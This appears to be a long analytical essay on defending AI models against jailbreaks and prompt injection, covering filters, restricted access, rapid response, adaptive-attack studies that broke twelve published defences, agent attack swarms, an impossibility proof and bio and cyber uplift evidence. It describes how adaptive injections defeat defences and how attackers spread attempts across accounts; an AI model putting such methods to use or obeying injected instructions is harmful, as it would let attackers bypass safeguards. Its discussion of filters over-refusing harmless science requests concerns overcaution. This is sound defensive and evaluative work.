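
In 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest version. Paid testers had found none for the previous version either, but experts outside the reward programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The result for the newest version is therefore good evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but much weaker evidence that none exist.

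### Filters for newer models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with additional filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When one of these flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A false alarm therefore does less harm, because the user still gets an answer, and strict filters become more reasonable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* reports that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no universal jailbreak, and that over 95% of sessions ran entirely on the stronger model. The filters therefore affected up to 5% of sessions, a much larger share than the 0.05% of traffic refused by the weapons filters.

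Anthropic's first check looks for jailbreak attempts, while OpenAI's looks for sensitive subjects such as biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added filters that read the model's internal activity, and for GPT-6 Astra it worked on recognising misuse spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests of the model without these filters, including some with attackers that adapt over several turns. These tests show how well the model refuses, but not how much harder the filters make an attack.

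At least one earlier OpenAI system failed a test of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. According to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, the experts needed six hours to find it, and a configuration problem then prevented the institute from checking OpenAI's fix. Universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's separate filters had taken 27 hours on average, but the testers and subject were different, so the comparison is weak evidence of which company's filters are better.

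### Limiting who can use a capability

A developer can also prevent misuse by limiting who can use a dangerous capability, so that it relies less on judging each message correctly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and operators of critical infrastructure, because the model could find and exploit security flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their software first.

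Claude Mythos 5, released two months later, is the same model as Fable 5 without some of the safeguards. Anthropic limited it to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Glasswing. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 was still available only to selected cybersecurity partners after the US government lifted temporary export controls at the end of June. ITPro reported that Anthropic planned a "more systematic trusted-access program" to widen access.

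Because the two versions have the same weights, restricting Mythos 5 protects the public only as well as Fable 5's filters do. A user who got past all of those filters would have the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. Withholding a model entirely avoids this weakness. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

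OpenAI gives users different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra. At launch, ordinary users could ask for defensive work such as secure code review, but the safeguards blocked requests to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). These stricter restrictions depend on detecting suspicious behaviour, so an attacker who goes unnoticed gets only the standard ones.

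Restricting access works only until someone else offers the same capability with weaker controls. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders time to prepare, but it could not limit access to GPT-5.5, whose safeguards the institute's experts had broken in six hours.

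### What blocking in advance costs

When dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous and the filter always catches it. If the filter also refuses 0.05% of the others, it blocks about 500 harmless requests for each dangerous one. This might be justified if the dangerous request could lead to an epidemic, but the mistaken refusals repeatedly affect the same group, people who ask scientific questions. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other filters did.

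In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent Fable 5 users to the weaker model. Users also have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, so even a system designed to block attacks in advance reduces privacy.

The loss may be greatest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack, while their opponents face no such limits. Bianco writes for Talos, a research group at Cisco, which sells security products. The concern is still reasonable, because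 a refusal that delays a student by a few minutes could do much more harm to a hospital during a break-in.

Restricted access avoids some of these refusals for people the developer approves, but makes outsiders wait. An independent researcher may have as good a reason to use Mythos 5 as a large company, but find it harder to get approval. AI News reported that Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards. This would help those biologists, but someone has to decide who is a legitimate biologist, and mistakenly approving a dangerous user would give that person unfiltered answers.

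None of these measures protects a model whose weights are public, so developers' last chance to restrict access is when they decide whether to publish. Public models also reduce the value of filters on private ones. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Frontier Model Forum's draft system for rating cyber jailbreaks, which gives the most weight to what a jailbreak adds to existing tools and less guarded models. If a public model can already do the same work, a jailbreak of a private one scores zero for capability gain. Strict filters are therefore easiest to justify for abilities that attackers cannot yet get elsewhere, and developers may need to relax them as those abilities spread.

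### Rapid response as a second layer

Most developers and researchers who want to block the first success also want a way to respond when blocking fails. Alwin Peng, lead author of *Rapid Response*, also co-wrote both papers on Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic recommends using its filters with other defences and notes that developers can quickly adapt the rules to new attacks. It has also corrected filters after release. A new filter for Fable 5 blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). OpenAI has a team ready to investigate new jailbreaks at any hour and tests each new model against known jailbreaks.

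Strong filters can make a rapid response easier because they force attackers to make more attempts. The only person who found a high-risk breach in Anthropic's newest version needed 30 hours, which would be more than 3,000 attempts at the testers' average rate of about 114 an hour. If the filter blocked many of them, a developer watching for repeated blocks might investigate the account before the attacker succeeded. Attackers who spread their attempts over many accounts would be harder to notice.

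The two positions differ mainly in how strict a new system should be. Peng and colleagues would let a developer start leniently, whereas OpenAI started Astra with restrictions that it expected to relax later. Starting strictly inconveniences more legitimate users in the first weeks, but the developer can fix that by loosening the filter. The developer can't take back instructions for a weapon once a lenient filter has let them through.

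## The case for trusting only defences that adaptive attackers have tested

A developer has to release a defence before anyone can attack it, so attackers can study it, try things against it and use whatever works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence deserves trust only if people who know how it works have tried as hard as they can to break it and failed. The team includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that build such defences.

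If a filter blocks all of 1,000 known jailbreaks, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of future attacks will succeed (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), but only if those attacks are random draws from the same collection. An attacker who finds that the filter stops all 1,000 will instead look for an attack unlike any of them, and the developer can learn almost nothing from the test about how the filter will handle it. The collection may also have become too easy, because its attacks worked on some earlier model and developers may since have trained on them. According to Nasr and colleagues, defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break.

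### Kerckhoffs's rule and the broken image defences

The rule that a defender should assume the attacker knows the design goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. Cryptographers now consider a system secure only if no attacker with a stated amount of computing power can break it. Nasr and colleagues apply a similar standard to AI defences. They do not consider a defence truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours.

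Researchers who tried to protect image classifiers from altered pictures learned the same lesson. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting such pictures. Carlini also co-wrote two later papers, Athalye et al. (2018) and Tramèr et al. (2020), which Nasr and colleagues cite as further examples of variants of simple, known attacks breaking defences published at leading conferences.

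One approach that did better was to generate new attacks throughout training, each aimed at the current version of the model, instead of training on a fixed set of altered pictures. Even this gave meaningful protection only against the types of attack used in training.

Language models are harder to test than image models. Software can find successful attacks on image models with little computation, and more reliably than people can. Attack software for language models is slow, and expert humans routinely outperform it. One well-known method sends the target 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens. Many researchers have therefore reused old lists of attacks, or run standard attack software with little computation. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier.

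### Attacks on twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences using reinforcement learning, automated search, human testers and gradient-based methods, which need access to a model's internals. For each defence, they chose the kinds of attack they thought most likely to work.

Only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. The user is the victim there, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

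| Type | Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks trusted text for the model's attention | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside material | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an instruction tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Disrupts internal activity that leads to harmful answers | 100% |
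| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on simulated injections | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on simulated injections | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Separate classifier | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Separate classifier | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Separate classifier | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Tests whether outside text stops a model from repeating a hidden key | Bypassed every time |
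| Secret check | MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 95% |

Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers used different tests and models for different defences, so the figures cannot be used to rank them.

The three training defences used attacks their developers had generated in advance, on the theory that enough variety would prepare a model for attacks it had not seen. Proliferation relies on a similar theory. MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

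The filters failed partly because many successful injections looked like ordinary office messages. Some of the filters also already interfered with ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its tasks without a filter and only 39% with either Protect AI's filter or PIGuard. PromptGuard had little effect on either the model's work or the attacks. The researchers showed the attackers each filter's confidence score, an advantage few real attackers would have.

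Keeping MELON's design secret would have helped the defender a little. The search succeeded in 95% of cases when the attacker had MELON's paper and code, and still succeeded in 76% when the attacker had no information about the defence.

### How two defences went from 1% to over 95%

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching both emphasise the user's request, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from it. The adaptive search found injections that instead present the attacker's task as a necessary part of the user's, so reminding the model of the user's request does not help against them.

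Nasr and colleagues report that a fixed attack succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against these defences, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The results vary by model. Each cell below gives the success rate of the fixed attack, then that of the adaptive search.

| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
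| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |

The 1% comes from Spotlighting on a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a developer would have seen that something was wrong even from the fixed attack. GPT-5 Mini is a better example of a misleading test, because the fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, yet the adaptive search succeeded in about half to three quarters of cases. Nasr and colleagues say that the prompting defences offered no improvement over an undefended model, but Spotlighting seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini, reducing the adaptive success rate from 75% to 47%.

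### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could see the system's reasoning and actions and whether each attempt had worked. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the people as a group succeeded in all 29 and the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual succeeded in 75%, and two others who tried all 29 did worse than the search. Because the perfect score combines many people's efforts, it is a reasonable measure of the threat to a public service that thousands of people attack, but it exaggerates what one person can do.

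Most individual attempts failed, and a defence could make them fail more often. When contestants attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the MELON defence and 0.4% with it. But MELON did not help every model. On GPT-5 with little reasoning, 1.9% of submissions succeeded without it and 2.4% with it.

### Adaptive tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by sending email or moving money. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025) tested eight defences for agents and got past each of them more than half of the time. Ordinary injections had succeeded only 9% of the time against one of the agents with no defence, so adaptive attacks did better against that agent with a defence than ordinary attacks did without one. A detector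 that caught 61% of ordinary injections caught 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other. Both agents used small, older models, and the attackers had full access to the models' internals, which they would not have with a commercial model such as Claude.

Developers have since made their models much harder to attack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed injections had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks collected from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that shared what they learned. It had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios.

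Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, resisting the attack in 66 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10, while the older Gemini 3.6 Flash and three leading open-weight models each resisted in one. The attacker's aim was always a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so a model could not block the attack by detecting harm. The researchers turned off the defences outside the Gemini models for these tests.

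The result depended on which model ran the attack. Within the first 150 attempts, three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Argon, while Argon succeeded against itself in 13 scenarios. A developer who had used only the weaker attackers would have reported a perfect score after an adaptive test. Such a score may not last once better attackers become available.

Attackers also did better when they kept a record of what had worked. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios when Argon attacked with no record of earlier successes, but in only 5% when the attacking agents could add each success to a shared record.

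Two newer defences have better results. The first works outside the model and limits what an agent can do, whatever the model has read. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks each action against a set of rules. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test was small, with one weak model and one handwritten attack. Rules about actions also do nothing to stop a chatbot from writing instructions for a weapon, because the harm is in the answer.

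OpenAI's approach resembles the one that worked for images. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that improves by competing against the models it attacks, and reports that OpenAI used this attacker to make GPT-5.6 highly robust to prompt injection and other attacks. So far the attacker has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that develop over a conversation.

### Vassilev's proof

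An adaptive test can reveal a weakness but cannot show that none exists. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), claims to prove that a weakness always exists. NIST summarises the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt.

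The proof adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev points out that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. He then considers a statement about a forbidden prompt x and a number n: "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", with length measured in bits. Only finitely many algorithms have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

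Suppose a checking system could confirm the statement for at least one prompt. Somebody could then write a program that tries every possible proof for every forbidden prompt until the checker accepts a proof, and then outputs the prompt it applies to. The program would need about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus other code whose length does not depend on n. If n is a million and the other code takes 10,000 bits, the program is about 10,020 bits long. But it would output a prompt that, according to the checker, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

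Vassilev concludes that, for any policy, some prompts will evade it and jailbreak the system, but the proof does not seem to establish this. The checker cannot confirm a fact about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that fact. For example, a filter that refuses every request is a finite set of rules, and no prompt gets past it. The conclusion is more plausible for a filter that must also let harmless requests through, but the proof does not use that condition.

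Two related papers do include it, although they concern guardrails that judge computer programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. A cautious guardrail can refuse the program, but it may then be refusing a safe one.

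These results depend on programs that can run forever, so they do not apply directly to a chatbot that reads and writes a limited amount of text. Vassilev offers a second version of his theorem for prompts of limited length. A developer could in principle check all of those prompts, but in practice there are far too many.

Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, it doesn't show how hard it is to find a prompt that works. His proof gives attackers no method for finding one, and the search might take an afternoon or might need more computing power than anyone has. Pérez-Acle says that his own theorems concern the worst case and give no probability of harm. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were not typical and came from programs built to cause trouble.

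Vassilev recommends continuously updating defences because he considers a perfect one impossible. He hopes the updates will make each new attack cost more to find than attackers can afford. A prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones, and the attacker must then search again. NIST's account lists three measures: teams that constantly look for new attacks, updates that block what they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

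### Large budgets, account bans and several layers

Few real attackers have the resources of the researchers in these tests. Nasr and colleagues ignored cost because they wanted to know whether each defence would hold at all, but many of their attacks needed few attempts. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches took 14 attempts or fewer. The highest median was 110 attempts, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. These figures leave out the searches that failed after 800 attempts, but they show that attackers could break most of these systems without a large budget.

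The number of attempts an attacker can make matters more against stronger models. Narisetty and colleagues cite an adaptive test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in which injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time, so some cases evidently resist repeated attempts.

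None of these attackers risked losing an account. Suppose a developer bans an account after ten blocked attempts, and an attacker succeeds on the 37th attempt after 36 blocked ones. The attacker would lose three accounts and succeed with the fourth. Without identity checks, the bans would delay the attacker only slightly. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers but triggered many flags. The paper recommends that developers monitor batches of requests together.

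Deployed systems also combine several defences. Nasr and colleagues evaluated each of the 12 separately, but report that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails. The public filters they attacked were small classifiers, much simpler than Anthropic's. In one comparison, Kurakin and colleagues tested the commercial version of Gemini 3.6 Flash with the outside defences switched on, and their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. With those defences off, a stronger attacker had succeeded against the same model in 99 of 100 scenarios. That attacker had far more attempts and faced different tasks, so the outside defences may account for only part of the gap.

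The best evidence that layered defences can work comes from tests that largely meet the standard Nasr and colleagues propose. Anthropic paid people to attack its newest combination of a probe and a filter. These attackers could learn from their failures and change their methods, but they achieved only one high-risk breach. A developer who takes adaptive testing seriously can therefore still rely on filters if capable people have tried hard to break them.

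### Defences that stay the same during an attack

Nasr and colleagues do not describe any of the 12 defences as updating itself after an attack. Google may change Model Armor without telling outsiders, so it could be an exception. Data Sentinel's developers trained it against simulated attackers that adapted to it, but this happened before release. In the experiments, the attacker could learn from hundreds of attempts against a defence that did not adapt to them.

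The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting a defence just because it passed a fixed test, but it did not test rapid response, in which the developer updates a filter after an attack. An attack that works 95% of the time today might fail tomorrow, once the developer has detected it and trained the filter on variants. The 12 success rates don't measure how likely that is.

Rapid response has not passed an adaptive test either, since neither RapidResponseBench nor Anthropic's test of proliferation let attackers respond to the updated filter. The three training defences give some reason to doubt that it would pass, since they too learned from examples of attacks and did badly against new ones. But their developers trained them once, whereas rapid response would retrain the filter on the attacks that had just got past it.

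Between updates, a rapid response system is as fixed as any of the 12 defences. Sangfor's takes at least 16 hours to produce a new filter, and an attacker who needs only 14 attempts could find a jailbreak, use it and leave before the update arrives. After the update, the attacker can study the new filter and start again. Vassilev's aim of making attacks too expensive is achievable if each correction makes the next attack harder to find. But if each new attack takes as few attempts as the last, the developer will have to keep updating without the system becoming safer.

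## Can one successful jailbreak cause a catastrophe?

Peng and colleagues doubt that rapid response alone is enough where a single answer can do substantial harm. They expect it to work better when each failure is "relatively low-stakes", because the developer can then correct the filter before serious harm builds up. Whether one jailbreak can cause a catastrophe depends partly on whether an attacker needs to use the jailbroken model for a long time or only for a few exchanges.

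### The low-stakes condition

Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, called a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Christiano studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and he wanted to solve a simpler version of that problem first. In a low-stakes situation, a developer doesn't have to foresee every difficult case, because retraining the system on its mistakes changes its behaviour before anything irreversible happens. Christiano called the rest of the problem "handling catastrophes" and said he did not quite know how to formulate it.

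He also gave a formal version. Let ρ be the greatest loss one decision can cause, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one. Then ρk is the total loss the system can cause before retraining. The goal is that the system's total loss over T decisions, compared with that of a system that always acts as intended, grows no faster than ρk√T. With a hundred times as many decisions, the limit on total loss would be only ten times as high, so the limit on average loss per decision would fall by 90%. But if one decision can cause a catastrophe, ρ is so large that the limit permits a catastrophe on the first day.

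In these terms, correcting jailbreaks faster reduces k. Restricting access to a dangerous capability reduces ρ, because a jailbreak then unlocks less.

The comparison is loose in some respects. Christiano was writing about a system's own mistakes, and his argument assumes that the developer can tell how bad each decision was. A developer who never detects a jailbreak cannot learn from it, so the delay has no upper limit. Researchers have proved limits of this kind only for simpler learning problems, though Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar from the neural networks behind modern AI. He also warns that a world of low-stakes decisions can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people can't understand what the AI is doing.

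### What a shorter window can prevent

In a simple model of jailbreaks, the number of forbidden answers users obtain before a correction equals the rate at which they obtain them multiplied by the window of exposure. At five answers a day for ten days, they obtain 50. How much a faster response would help depends on what users want the answers for.

Suppose each answer is a convincing scam letter that does about as much harm as the last. Total harm is then proportional to the number of answers. Halving the window to five days halves the harm, and each day the developer saves prevents the same amount.

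Now suppose the harm requires 200 answers, perhaps because the attacker is working on a long technical project. If the correction arrives on day 10, the attacker has only 50 answers, and the response has prevented the harm. At five answers a day, even a 39-day window would be short enough. But attackers keep the answers they have, and someone who collects 50 from each of four jailbreaks will have all 200. Anthropic's plan for its weapons filters allows for a powerful public jailbreak on up to 73 days a year, which would give the same attacker 365 answers. To prevent this kind of harm, a developer therefore has to limit the total time during which any jailbreak is available, as well as the length of each window.

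If an attacker needs only one answer to cause a catastrophe, patching the jailbreak after one hour instead of ten days won't prevent that catastrophe. The faster patch can still stop a second person from using the same jailbreak to cause another.

The constant rate is a simplification. Use of a popular jailbreak may start slowly and grow as people share it. If users obtain one answer on the first day and the daily number then doubles, they have 31 answers after five days and 1,023 after ten. Halving the window from ten days to five therefore prevents 97% of the harm. But an attacker who expects a quick correction may ask everything in the first hour, and a shorter window would then prevent very little.

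### The chance of at least one success

When one successful jailbreak is enough to cause a catastrophe, the average number of successes matters less than the chance of at least one. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The 240-fold reduction that Peng and colleagues achieved against known strategies would lower a 24% success rate to 0.1%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 24% each | At 0.1% each |
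|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 94% | 1% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Over 1,000 attempts, the improvement cuts the expected number of successes from 240 to one. If harm is proportional to the number of successes, that removes more than 99% of it. But the chance of at least one success falls only from near certainty to 63%. To bring that chance below 1%, the developer would have to cut the success rate to about one in 100,000. Anthropic's paid testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so they would need only about nine hours to make 1,000.

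Real attempts depart from independence in ways that push the figure in different directions.

When attempts fail for the same reason, the chance of success is lower than the figures in the table. Suppose one technique in a thousand always works and the others never do. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but an attacker who picks one technique at random and repeats it 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance of success. The danger then comes from the number of attackers. If 1,000 people each pick a technique at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them picks one that works, and that person can keep using it until the developer fixes the filter.

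Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance per attempt and doubles it after every 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success reaches about 50% after 300 attempts, compared with 26% for an attacker who learns nothing. Attackers who share what they learn should improve even faster.

The developer's reactions lower the figure, since a filter update or an account ban may interrupt the series of attempts before one succeeds. The figure is also lower because an answer that counts as a success in a test may not be useful to an attacker. If only one successful answer in 100 is complete and correct enough to cause the harm, 1,000 attempts with a 0.1% chance of success each have about a 1% chance overall of producing such an answer.

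These effects don't cancel out predictably. Repeated failure evidently outweighed learning in the adaptive test of Claude Opus 4.5 that Narisetty and colleagues cite, but a more capable attacker might have reversed that result. The table's 63% for 1,000 attempts is best read as a warning that a low success rate per attempt can leave a high overall risk, rather than as a forecast.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

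Whether a single answer could be enough for a biological weapon depends on who receives it. The best evidence about beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them had access to the internet and a well-equipped laboratory, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on tasks that model the construction of a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

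The researchers used models without safety classifiers, so participants were roughly in the position of someone with a jailbreak that the developer never fixes. They each asked about 23 questions a day, or around 850 over the sessions an average participant attended. Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

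For these novices, hundreds of answers did not measurably raise the chance of finishing, and one answer is very unlikely to have done so. The results don't fit the additive model either. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only later task with enough successes to make this comparison. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or suggested the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean.

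The models seemed to help a little. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with access to the models than without. When growing cells, 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, and those with access succeeded about six days sooner. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling.

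The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on completion. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of one group and 40% of the other to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A real attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one continuous project, none of which the trial required. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, and could use the models at home in the evening, which the trial did not allow. The researchers caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

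Models have also improved since the trial. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This is consistent with the trial, because most beginners may still fail to get a working result even if a model helps them get further. But it means developers can't rely on the 2025 result to show that today's models are safe to release without filters.

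### Experts and well-resourced groups

People who already have most of the skills may need much less from a model. Anthropic tested how much Mythos 5 could help with long, multi-step projects rather than single questions and answers, because making these weapons is prone to failure and has many bottlenecks. It concluded that the model could significantly help well-resourced groups, and thought it might now be able to replace world-class human experts in a few areas.

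The strongest result came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose, protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them experts in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using language models. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a plant disease expert had produced better and more feasible plans than all three teams with one. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI.

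That estimate rests on the graders' judgement and only six teams, so the exact amount of time saved is uncertain, but it still weakens the argument that serious misuse takes long enough for a developer to intervene. An attacker who once needed the model for months might now finish the planning in two long days, while Anthropic may need up to ten days to make even a routine adjustment to its filters.

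The laboratory work would still take time, and if something failed in week six, the attacker might go back to the model with a new question. A patch made by then could stop the model from answering. This would help less against a team of experienced biologists, who might solve the problem without the model.

Other tests by Anthropic suggest that no single exchange with Mythos 5 would have been enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic asked five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. Every plan had critical gaps when examined closely. Reviewers repeatedly had to make the model correct over-optimistic plans, and some of its errors would have ruined a project if nobody had caught them. Getting useful work from the model therefore took skill and a long conversation.

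The more worrying case is a group that lacks only one piece of knowledge. Several reviewers said Mythos 5 gave design help that "few people could provide on demand". If a capable group lacked only such help, one session or even one answer might be enough. Anthropic concluded in September, though "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 still could not functionally replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. According to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, the newest automated test Anthropic uses for this threshold dates from May 2026.

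### When one session contains a whole attack

One successful jailbreak of a chatbot usually produces one forbidden answer, which the user must then act on to cause harm. An AI agent can do the work itself. If someone jailbreaks an agent into attacking a network at the start of a session, the agent may spend hours searching for weaknesses, writing and trying tools, and moving from one computer to another. This still counts as one failure, but it is far larger than one forbidden answer.

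An AI model can complete a long cyberattack in one session, at least in simulation. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 32 steps, from the first survey of the network to a complete takeover, of which the model completed 22 on average. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished the attack in six of ten attempts. A user who got past Mythos Preview's safeguards in April would have had the weaker version, so the potential harm from one jailbreak can increase without the release of a new model.

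Researchers track this growth by estimating a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long human experts take. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software tasks. Using METR's data, AISI calculated that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. For cyber tasks, AISI's own estimate in February 2026 was a doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend predicted.

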